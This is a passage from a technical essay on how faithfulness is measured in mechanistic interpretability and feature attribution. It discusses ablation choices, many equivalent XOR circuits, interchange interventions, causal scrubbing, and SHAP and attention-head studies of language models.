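The other answer is that the replacement introduces error, because it disturbs the computation that the tester wants to study. On this view, the circuit or word makes a definite contribution in the model's normal run, and a replacement can misrepresent it. Geng and colleagues reason this way when they treat context distortion as a cause of wrong rankings, and they say that nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without causing this distortion. Hase and colleagues' argument about the mask token also fits this view, since people who read a heatmap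 don't want to learn about the random seed.

Each answer is right about some cases. The choice of replacement is part of the claim when someone can state the different questions that two replacements are used to test, as with position in X-Proportion. It is an error when the replacements differ in a way that doesn't correspond to different questions. For example, a mean over a handful of prompts is a worse estimate than a mean over many, and a model's collapse when most of its edges are set to zero is weak evidence about any circuit. The choice between mean and resample ablation is often harder to classify, and Miller and colleagues admit that neither is clearly correct in general.

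When a researcher cannot tell which kind of case it is, it is sensible to report the result under several replacements. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for its sets of attention heads, and does not assume that there is a single circuit independent of the method. Some results change little across replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads in the IOI circuit by ablating heads in combination, and scores its rankings on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its scores stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements. Ablating one head at a time gave scores from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation.

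## Whether matching outputs is enough or the computation must match

A circuit's score compares only outputs, even if the circuit keeps that score under every replacement. Some researchers accept an explanation if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control the model. Others say faithfulness concerns the steps the model takes, so an explanation that reaches the model's answers by different steps is unfaithful.

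For example, the exclusive-or function (XOR) can be computed in more than one way. It takes two inputs, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One method checks that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND), and returns 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks for "$A$ but not $B$" and "$B$ but not $A$", and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

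| $A$ | $B$ | OR | NAND | $A$ but not $B$ | $B$ but not $A$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the same final column and differ only in the intermediate columns, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which one a network uses.

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

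Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) name the two requirements in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They find this sense in Wang and colleagues' work on the IOI circuit. An explanation is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. The OR and NAND explanation is behaviourally faithful to any network that computes XOR, but explanatorily faithful only to one that computes OR and NAND as intermediate steps.

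This definition assumes that the model contains something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of how the model computes its outputs, in terms of the structure it has learned. They argue that training data has regularities because the world does, and that a model that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them. They conclude that the model's internals should have a structure that can be described far more briefly than by listing all its outputs, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. They also argue that each model has only one ur-explanation.

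The argument is most convincing for networks that have learned a compact rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a model may have memorised some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", in which case its ur-explanation might be long and uninteresting. They also assume that people could understand the algorithms of models that generalise, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

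What counts as a match is also unclear. A layer of a language model outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers, while an explanation of the IOI circuit uses variables such as "the name that occurs twice". Comparing them requires someone to supply a mapping between the two. If many mappings or algorithms pass the tests, the tests cannot show which explanation is true, even if only one is.

### Many circuits with the same answers

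Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens in very small networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR from slightly noisy inputs. They then tested every possible circuit by deleting all the other neurons and connections and running it on its own. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right.

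Next they asked which logic gate each neuron in these circuits computes. More than one answer can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only $B$ is 1, 0.7 when only $A$ is 1, and 1.2 when both are 1. If values above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies $A$, and with a threshold of 1.0 it computes AND.

Later neurons rule out some of these interpretations, because an interpretation has to be consistent from one layer to the next:

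$$\tau_j\big(\text{NN}(h)\big) = \text{Alg}\big(\tau_{\text{PA}_j}(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activations that feed neuron $j$, NN is what the network computes from them, and Alg is the proposed gate. The mapping $\tau$ translates activations into 0s and 1s, with $\tau_{\text{PA}_j}$ for the neurons that feed $j$ and $\tau_j$ for $j$ itself. The two sides are equal if running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gate. An average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit met this condition, 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swap 0 and 1.

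When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of interpretations rose with size from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, since they searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. These networks are far simpler than large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

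The counts probably overstate the conflict between explanations. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and few people would say the two conflict. Other circuits may be duplicates within the network, like $a$ and $b$ in the three-feature model, and a complete explanation would then include both. The test is also lenient, because a circuit passes if it gives the right 0 or 1, even if its raw output differs from the network's. Conflicting claims about what one neuron computes are harder to dismiss, although a neuron with four output levels is strictly neither an OR gate nor an AND gate.

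### Similar circuits that behave differently

Even when circuits share many components, it can matter which one a researcher finds, because they may not be equally faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced the circuit search method EAP-IG and compared its circuits with those of an earlier method, EAP. Both kinds of circuit shared many nodes with reference circuits from direct ablation experiments, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. The paper concludes that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. One possible reason is that node overlap ignores connections, so a circuit can contain the right attention heads but lack an edge that carries the answer to the output.

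The overlap score also depends on details that papers may not report. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in its circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.666 on examples that both models solved, which suggests that the models largely share a circuit.

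But many heads were tied, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028. For example, if 200 heads tied for first place in both models, taking the first ten would give identical lists and an overlap of 1, while taking ten at random would give an average overlap of about 0.03. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, barely above the random baseline of 0.155.

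Other claims about the circuits had stronger support. The ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They also found that the circuits for proofs combining several rules had some components that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing those components from the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. These components therefore matter for combining rules, even though the evidence that the two models share a circuit depended on a tie-breaking rule.

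### Swapping internal values

To distinguish explanations that give the same outputs, a tester has to intervene inside the network. One way is an *interchange intervention*, which makes the same change to the explanation and the network and checks whether they respond alike. It comes from work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a valid simplification of a more detailed one. The test has four steps:

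1. Write down a candidate algorithm, and choose which neurons are supposed to hold each of its intermediate variables.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm and the network on both.
3. Change one variable of the algorithm to its value on the source input, and work out the new output for the base input. In the network, replace the activations of the corresponding neurons with their values on the source input, and let the base run finish.
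4. Check whether the two outputs agree. The share of swaps on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), and 1 is perfect.

For XOR, let the base be $(0,0)$ and the source $(1,1)$, both of which give an output of 0. If the network computes OR and NAND, replacing the base's OR value with the source's makes both values 1, so the output should change to 1. If it uses the other method, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so no swap changes anything. The swap therefore helps distinguish the two methods, even though their original outputs are the same.

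Many explanations can pass even this test. Méloux and colleagues tried every way of assigning neurons in their XOR network to the two methods' intermediate variables. They found 159 assignments with a perfect IIA, including some for each method. The methods disagree about the swap above, so they can both be right only about different neurons. In the larger experiment, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as network size increased, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

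Part of the problem is that IIA tests only the neurons to which the tester has assigned a variable. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction is stricter, because it requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally any component it leaves out. They think this would help, but they did not test whether only one explanation would meet these requirements. The method also lacks a systematic way to choose which algorithms to try.

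*Causal scrubbing* tests the same kind of hypothesis by making many swaps at once. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and others. A hypothesis about what a component computes implies that some inputs are interchangeable for that component. Working back from the output, the tester replaces each component's activation with its activation on a random input for which the hypothesis predicts the same value. Components the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average performance should not fall.

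Suppose the hypothesis about an XOR network is that one neuron computes OR and another computes NAND. If so, on the input $(0,1)$, the OR neuron's activation can be replaced with its activation on $(1,1)$, because OR is 1 for both inputs. The NAND neuron's activation can be replaced with its activation on $(0,0)$, because NAND is 1 for both inputs. The output should still be 1, although XOR is 0 for both $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. If the two neurons actually compute "$A$ but not $B$" and "$B$ but not $A$", both replacement activations are 0, and the network wrongly returns 0.

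Causal scrubbing can detect when a hypothesis leaves out a distinction the network makes, but not when it adds one the network does not make. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as interchangeable allows no swaps, so it always passes. The test also depends only on how a hypothesis groups the inputs, so OR and its opposite, NOR, always get the same result. Combining activations from several inputs can also put the network into a state it never normally reaches, which is an objection to ablation too.

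### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research against three strict requirements. The first, *equivalence*, is that the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the higher task score on a random prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

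They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit should have the higher score on between 40% and 60% of prompts.

*Independence* tests whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If it does, knocking it out should leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. The researchers measure how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other and compare that with the dependence after shuffling the scores.

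*Minimality* requires that the circuit have no unnecessary edges. The test adds random paths to the circuit and measures how much the score changes when an edge on one of those paths is removed. This gives a baseline for unnecessary edges, and removing one of the circuit's own edges should usually change the score more.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
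| Compiled program: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two compiled programs passed all three tests. Their true circuits are known, so this result is a useful check on the tests. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Researchers found both in very small transformers. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which come from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

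In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were both significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test depends only on which score is higher. A circuit that scores 3 higher than the model on half of the prompts and 3 lower on the other half would pass, while one that always scores 0.001 lower would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. Most importantly for this dispute, all three tests use task scores, so a circuit could pass them all even if the researcher who found it was wrong about what each of its heads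 does.

### How far output agreement constrains the algorithm

Defenders of output tests can reply that agreement over enough inputs does constrain the algorithm. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, support part of this reply. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes and the algorithm it uses to compute it. They argue that a circuit must match the model's function to match its algorithm, so a difference in outputs is evidence of a difference in algorithms. But they call output agreement "only a crude surrogate" for agreement between algorithms, and use it because there is no unified way to measure whether algorithms agree.

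Testing every input can identify a function without identifying the algorithm that computes it. XOR, for example, is one of 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Each observed output of XOR rules out half of the remaining functions, so after all four inputs only XOR is left. But Méloux and colleagues count 56 different formulas for XOR with at most three levels of gates, and no further test of these outputs can distinguish between them. Richer outputs can sometimes help. Zhong and colleagues used differences in the logits as evidence that their Clock and Pizza networks used different algorithms, although later researchers disputed that conclusion.

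Testing many inputs is most useful for ruling out lucky matches. Wu and colleagues describe one prompt on which a circuit with 31 edges came fairly close to the model, with $|1 - f| = 0.267$, where $f$ is recovered performance. When they allowed more edges, $|1 - f|$ rose to about 80. Values this large come partly from dividing by a very small number, but the example shows that a close match on one prompt is weak evidence that a circuit is good. A close match on each of thousands of varied prompts is much less likely to be luck.

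It is hard to say how many inputs are enough for a language task, though. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, in which GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. The researchers conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of templates. Rai and colleagues similarly found that circuits often fail to transfer between versions of a task.

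### Whether there has to be one explanation

Pragmatists accept that many explanations can fit a model and don't see this as a problem. As Méloux and colleagues describe this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict the model, control it or make decisions. They cite a dispute over Distributed Alignment Search, a method that uses gradient descent to find where a network stores the variables of a proposed algorithm. Critics said its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so its explanations might misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still predict and control the model. Physicists already accept more than one explanation in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

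However, control requires more than matching outputs. Suppose someone wants to make an XOR network compute OR. If the network combines OR and NAND, holding the NAND value at 1 does this. If it instead checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, holding either check at 1 makes the output always 1, and holding it at 0 leaves only the other check, so neither edit works. Both explanations predict the unedited network's outputs perfectly, but only one leads to the right edit. A pragmatist who wants control therefore needs an explanation that is right about the parts they plan to change, and interchange interventions come close to testing that.

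Wu and colleagues give an example of failed control in GPT-2 small. They took the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a prompt that begins "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit scored −0.224, so the wrong forms became more likely than the right ones. This single pair of prompts does not show how often such failures occur.

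Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the pragmatists that the best explanation depends partly on its use. They say that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a much more precise one. But they want even a rough explanation to describe the model's own mechanism. The disagreement matters most when people rely on an explanation for untested inputs or edits, because explanations that agree on every existing test can make different predictions there.

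## Claims of faithfulness that hold in one field and not in another

Some disagreements about faithfulness arise because different fields use the words "complete" and "sufficient" for different quantities. Two researchers can get the same number from the same experiment and still disagree about whether an explanation is complete or sufficient. The problem gets worse when a study takes a method from one field and reports the result in the terms of another.

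### Words that change meaning

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, propose a common framework for evaluating its methods. One of their measures is for methods that replace part of a network's activations with a reconstruction. If $L$ is the model's loss (its error on the task), loss recovery is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

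This score is 1 when the model does as well with the reconstruction as with its own activations, and 0 when it does no better than after ablation. The score has the same form as the ratio $f$, which circuit researchers call faithfulness, but Barez and colleagues list the score under "completeness". Their heading "attribution faithfulness" mainly covers whether importance scores agree with the measured effects of intervening on components. That is closer to how feature attribution researchers use the word "faithfulness".

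The table applies the competing meanings to the three-feature model, $s = 0.1 + 0.6\max(a,b) + 0.2\,c$, with all three features present.

| Word | Where | Meaning | In the three-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Feature attribution | The scores add up to the output minus the output for the reference input | Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) are complete; occlusion scores (0, 0, 0.2) are not |
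| Completeness | Wang and colleagues' circuit criteria | The circuit leaves out nothing the model uses | $\{a, c\}$ is incomplete because it lacks $b$ |
| Completeness | Barez and colleagues | How much of the behaviour the chosen parts account for | $\{a, c\}$ accounts for the whole score |
| Sufficiency | ERASER | The drop when only the rationale is left (lower is better) | 0.2 for $\{a\}$ |
| Sufficiency | Carton and colleagues' normalised version | One minus that drop as a share of the drop to an empty input (higher is better) | 0.75 for $\{a\}$ |
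| Sufficiency | Barez and colleagues | The share of the full score that remains (higher is better) | 0.78 for $\{a\}$ |
| Fidelity | Feature attribution | Another word for faithfulness; "infidelity" is the squared prediction error | Occlusion scores have zero infidelity for single features |
| Fidelity | Circuits built from substitute parts | How closely the substitute reproduces the part it replaces | Does not apply |

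The three sufficiency figures are for the same explanation of the same model. The third is slightly higher than Carton and colleagues' because it does not subtract the score for an empty input, so an empty explanation would still score 0.11.

"Fidelity" has a second meaning because some researchers look for circuits in an altered network, where they have replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute whose features are easier to interpret. If the substitute is a poor copy, a circuit can describe the altered network perfectly and still be wrong about the original. A low infidelity score for an attribution would not rule out this error.

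The survey also uses "faithful" in more than one way. According to its discussion of circuit verification, researchers often consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. By that standard, $\{a, c\}$ is not faithful despite its perfect $f$, because it is hardly necessary for the behaviour.

### Restored attention heads in a media-bias classifier

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both rationales and circuits in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*. They trained classifiers to detect bias in news sentences, using 2,762 sentences from US outlets. Experts had labelled each sentence and marked the words responsible in the biased ones, on average fewer than two per sentence. The researchers used base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, training each once in the standard way and once with a penalty for attention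 that did not match the experts' marks, which gave eight models.

They evaluated two kinds of explanation. The first scores each token by the model's attention. They compared these scores with the experts' marks using the AUROC, which is the probability that a marked token gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5. The best of three scoring methods reached 0.54 to 0.69, depending on the model. As Chen and colleagues say, this comparison measures plausibility.

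The second kind of explanation is a set of attention heads. To find them, the researchers masked the words the experts had marked and ran the model on the masked sentence. They then restored one head at a time to its output on the original sentence, and ranked the heads by how much this changed the prediction. Finally, they restored up to 30 of the top-ranked heads together.

They did not read the prediction from the classifier's own output layer. They trained a separate linear probe, a logistic regression that predicts bias from the model's last internal vector. The quantity they tracked, $\Delta P$, is the gap between the probe's average probability of bias for biased sentences and for unbiased ones. Their main score is

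$$\text{retention} = \frac{\Delta P(\text{only these heads restored})}{|\Delta P(\text{original sentences})|}$$

Chen and colleagues say this score measures "mechanistic faithfulness". They also ran the reverse test, keeping the original sentence but replacing the same heads' outputs with those from the masked sentence. A second score, rescue, is the gap with only these heads restored minus the gap that remains without them. The table gives results for 30 heads in four of the eight models, and its last two columns are calculated from the reported gaps.

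| Model | Original gap | Rescue | Share of the gap the heads restore | Share left without the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 0.306 | 0.091 | 57% | 27% |
| BERT-large, standard | 0.016 | −0.001 | 92% | 98% |
| RoBERTa-base, attention penalty | 0.087 | 0.046 | 49% | −4% |
| RoBERTa-large, standard | 0.047 | 0.019 | 7% | −33% |

BERT-large has the highest retention in the study, but the gap is almost as large without those heads. The heads are nearly sufficient to produce the gap but hardly necessary, like the circuit $\{a, c\}$. In RoBERTa-large, the heads restore very little of the gap, but removing them reverses it, so they are necessary but far from sufficient. RoBERTa-large has a positive rescue score and BERT-large a slightly negative one, so rescue and retention rank the two models in opposite orders. The same number of heads is also a larger share of BERT-base,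 which has 144 heads, than of BERT-large, which has 384.

Across the eight models in the study, plausible highlights did not consistently go with high retention. Standard RoBERTa-base had the most plausible highlights but a retention of only 29%. Chen and colleagues conclude that plausibility and mechanistic faithfulness are different properties and that researchers should evaluate them separately.

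A rationale researcher would not accept any stronger claim, such as that the study tested whether the highlighted words explain the classifier's decisions. Testing that would require masking the words with the most attention and checking whether the classifier's probability fell, but the study masked words that experts had chosen. Chen and colleagues introduce the circuit test by noting that attention scores do not show whether a model relies on the highlighted tokens, but a test of attention heads does not show this either.

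Circuit researchers would object to the probe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that a probe can be perfectly accurate about information that the model never uses. In this study the probe and the classifier clearly differ. Standard BERT-large's own output separates biased from unbiased sentences fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.812, but the probe's average probabilities for the two classes differ by only 0.016. A score of 92% on such a small gap is weak evidence about how the classifier decides.

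Unlike $f$, retention also does not correct for the gap that remains when the marked words are masked and no heads are restored. This probably matters little for most of the models, since restoring a single head gives a gap close to zero. In standard BERT-base, however, restoring one head already gives a retention of 18%. If nearly all of that comes from the rest of the masked sentence, the corrected figure for 30 heads would be about 47% instead of 57%.

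Chen and colleagues can answer much of this criticism. They never call the highlights faithful, and their conclusion warns against treating the two properties as interchangeable. They added the rescue score because a ratio can mislead when the gap is small. They also state that the circuits are approximate and neither unique nor complete, and that eight models are too few for firm conclusions. They chose the probe so that one procedure would work on both architectures, whose output layers differ. That is a fair reason, but it would have been better to report the classifier's own output as well. Only a narrow result holds up against all these objections. In standard BERT-base, restoring 30 heads brings back about half of the difference that a probe detects, and removing them eliminates almost three quarters of it.

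### SHAP scores for a language model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, moved SHAP in the other direction, from input features to internal ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in this case 32,768 features in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which does not show how the feature affects the output.

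They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. SHAP then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output. To test the scores, they took 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. They raised each feature's activation at the last token, which they call steering, and measured how much this changed GPT-2's own logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

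The table gives the rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, and the measured effects. "Size" ignores the signs of both, and "direction" includes them.

| Score for each feature | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The linear probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

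Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that the attributions correspond poorly to causal effects, and that agreement between methods is no substitute for an intervention. For the neural network probe, the attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the causal effects. The point about agreement is convincing because the three methods explain the same probe and use the same reference sentences, so if the probe is wrong about GPT-2, all three will be wrong.

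A SHAP user would reject the conclusion that SHAP is unfaithful, because the SHAP values explain the probe correctly and the test measured GPT-2. For a linear probe, the values are exact, and they add up to the difference between the probe's output on a review and its average output on the reference sentences.

Xie and Al-Moubayed did this on purpose. They argue that the explanation is supposed to be about the language model, so it should be judged against that model. This makes sense for people who want to use such scores to understand GPT-2. But a low correlation could then come from SHAP or from a probe that relies on features GPT-2 does not use in the same way, and the test can't separate the two. The weights' correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects suggests that the linear probe captures something GPT-2 uses, so the probe is probably not the only cause.

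Much of the failure on direction probably comes from averaging. For the linear probe, the averaged SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j \, (\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in the 2,000 reviews and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 reference sentences. Both groups come from the same dataset, so the two averages estimate the same number and their difference is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average of 0.50 in the reference sentences. If its average in the test reviews happens to be 0.48, its score is −0.04, and if it happens to be 0.53, its score is 0.06. The sign is close to a coin toss, although raising this feature always raises the probe's output.

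Chance could also explain some of the correlation for size, because a feature whose activation varies a lot will tend to have a larger gap between the two averages. Xie and Al-Moubayed also raised each feature in proportion to its usual activation, so features with large activations were increased more.

Steering and SHAP also involve different changes to a feature. Raising a feature by a fixed amount changes a linear probe's output by the weight times that amount, so the weight correctly predicts the effect of steering. A SHAP value predicts the effect of returning the feature to its average. This fits Yeh and colleagues' result that each kind of change has its own best attribution.

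Xie and Al-Moubayed recognise that averaging loses information, and they also tested SHAP on individual reviews. For 100 reviews, they set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with that review's SHAP scores. Among features active in the review, the linear probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. They rightly describe this as an advantage for individual scores, but 0.144 is still weak, and most of the difference comes from the averaged scores' negative correlation.

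They also edited sentences so they would know what caused a change in sentiment. SHAP distinguished the changed features from unrelated ones with an AUROC of 0.792 when they added a clause with a sentiment word, but 0.520, barely above guessing, when they deleted the only sentiment word. They infer that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence.

Another possible explanation is the reference value. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored the edited sentence against an average over training sentences. With the linear probe, a feature that is inactive in the edited sentence therefore gets a score of $-w_j \mu_j$, whether the deletion turned it off or it had never been active. Using the original sentence as the reference would distinguish these cases, but they ruled that out because the scores would then be proportional to the changes in activation, making success almost automatic.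 A feature attribution researcher could reply that the original sentence is the right reference for measuring what the deletion changed.

The correlation of 0.256 also calls for some caution. It remained significant after correction for multiple tests when the researchers used all 116 features. When they repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no result for any method remained significant after correction across all the draws, although samples that small would often miss a real effect. The researchers also point out that the study covers one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task.

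Chen and colleagues measured effects on a probe and drew conclusions about a classifier, while Xie and Al-Moubayed explained a probe and measured effects on a language model. In each study, the word "faithfulness" does not specify whether the explanation is faithful to the probe or to the other model.

### One framework for all attribution

Several groups have proposed ways to prevent such misunderstandings. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature attribution and component attribution are the same activity applied to different objects. It includes a third kind, data attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on an output. All three use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Researchers have applied Shapley values, for example, to input features, training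 examples and neurons. All three also share a test, which is to remove the thing scored and compare the effect with its score.

Describing different attribution methods in the same terms is useful for developing methods, and it can make assumptions easier to see. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that eight feature attribution methods, including LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model near an input. The methods differ only in which nearby inputs they consider and how they penalise errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that component attribution might have a similar description. Describing the SHAP study this way would require stating that the function being approximated is the probe.

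Methods that share a technique can still support different claims. Removing a word and ablating an attention head are both perturbations, but one tests the effect of part of the input and the other tests the effect of part of the model. A circuit is also a claim about a set of components working together, which scoring each component separately does not capture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that metrics define importance in different ways and call for more reliable ones. But if the metrics test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, better measurement will not make them agree.

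Zhang and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. One is that the fields have benefited from developing separately and have their own standards of comparison. Component attribution, for instance, can naturally be compared with model pruning, which has no equivalent for heatmaps. Another objection comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who observed that different communities attach different meanings to the same terms. Zhang and colleagues consider this compatible with their view. It is compatible with a shared list of techniques, but it is also a reason not to expect a shared faithfulness score.

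### A definition by agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, proposes a stricter definition. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a given model, a given family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within $\xi$.
- Validity: the model's training prepared it for the altered states that the interventions produce.

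This would have helped in both case studies, because it requires naming the model and the set of interventions. It also separates two problems that a single score combines. The first is poor agreement, as when averaged SHAP values don't match the direction of steering effects. The second is validity, as when people object that deleting words or averaging activations produces inputs or states the model has never encountered.

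However, the validity condition would rule out the IOI circuit and nearly every other published circuit, because almost no existing language model was trained to handle ablated heads. Guide Labs accepts a similar consequence, arguing that methods applied after ordinary training do not guarantee faithfulness. It says that probes, sparse autoencoders and gradients fail on agreement, and that perturbation methods such as SHAP fail on validity. These verdicts are too general, because by the company's own definition SHAP could be valid for a model trained on masked inputs, and gradients could agree with the effects of sufficiently small changes.

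Guide Labs also has an interest in the outcome, since the paper presents the company's own model, Steerling-8B, as one that meets such conditions. The model computes each output logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so the effect of changing a concept's contribution can be found by addition. This makes the predicted and actual effects agree exactly, but it doesn't explain the earlier layers, which compute the concepts. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

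The proposal's distinction between a correct number and a correct label applies well beyond that model. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its score can exactly predict the effect of changing the variable, even though the label misleads people about what the model used. The name a researcher gives to an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature can mislead in the same way, and agreement tests would not detect it.

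### Checklists and standard protocols

The ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is less demanding. Authors should report the model, the exact output they explain, what counts as a feature, the reference value, how they define a missing feature, and any sampling. They should also report which mathematical rules the method obeys, at least one sanity check, at least one measure of faithfulness or stability (one of each in the detailed version), and the known ways the method could fail in their setting. A short invented example for a credit model gives the output (the probability of default), the 14 features and the 1,000 reference records, with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

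The checklist's first item alone would show the difference between what SHAP explained and what the steering test measured. Xie and Al-Moubayed report both, so a checklist mainly helps readers who might otherwise see only the word "unfaithful". The item on faithfulness is the weak point because it lets authors choose infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, retraining, or a deletion curve, and these can rank explanations in opposite orders. Two papers could therefore follow the checklist fully and still make incompatible claims. The checklist, which is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, also excludes circuits, on the grounds that they answer a different question and don't give a list of scores for input features.

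Barez and colleagues cover circuits and ask for more evidence. They want researchers to test a method under all five of their headings, which also include stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, and to publish unfavourable results with favourable ones. They also want comparisons with simple baselines, including the same number of randomly chosen components. The results table in the media-bias study has no row for random components, so readers can't tell how much 30 random heads would restore.

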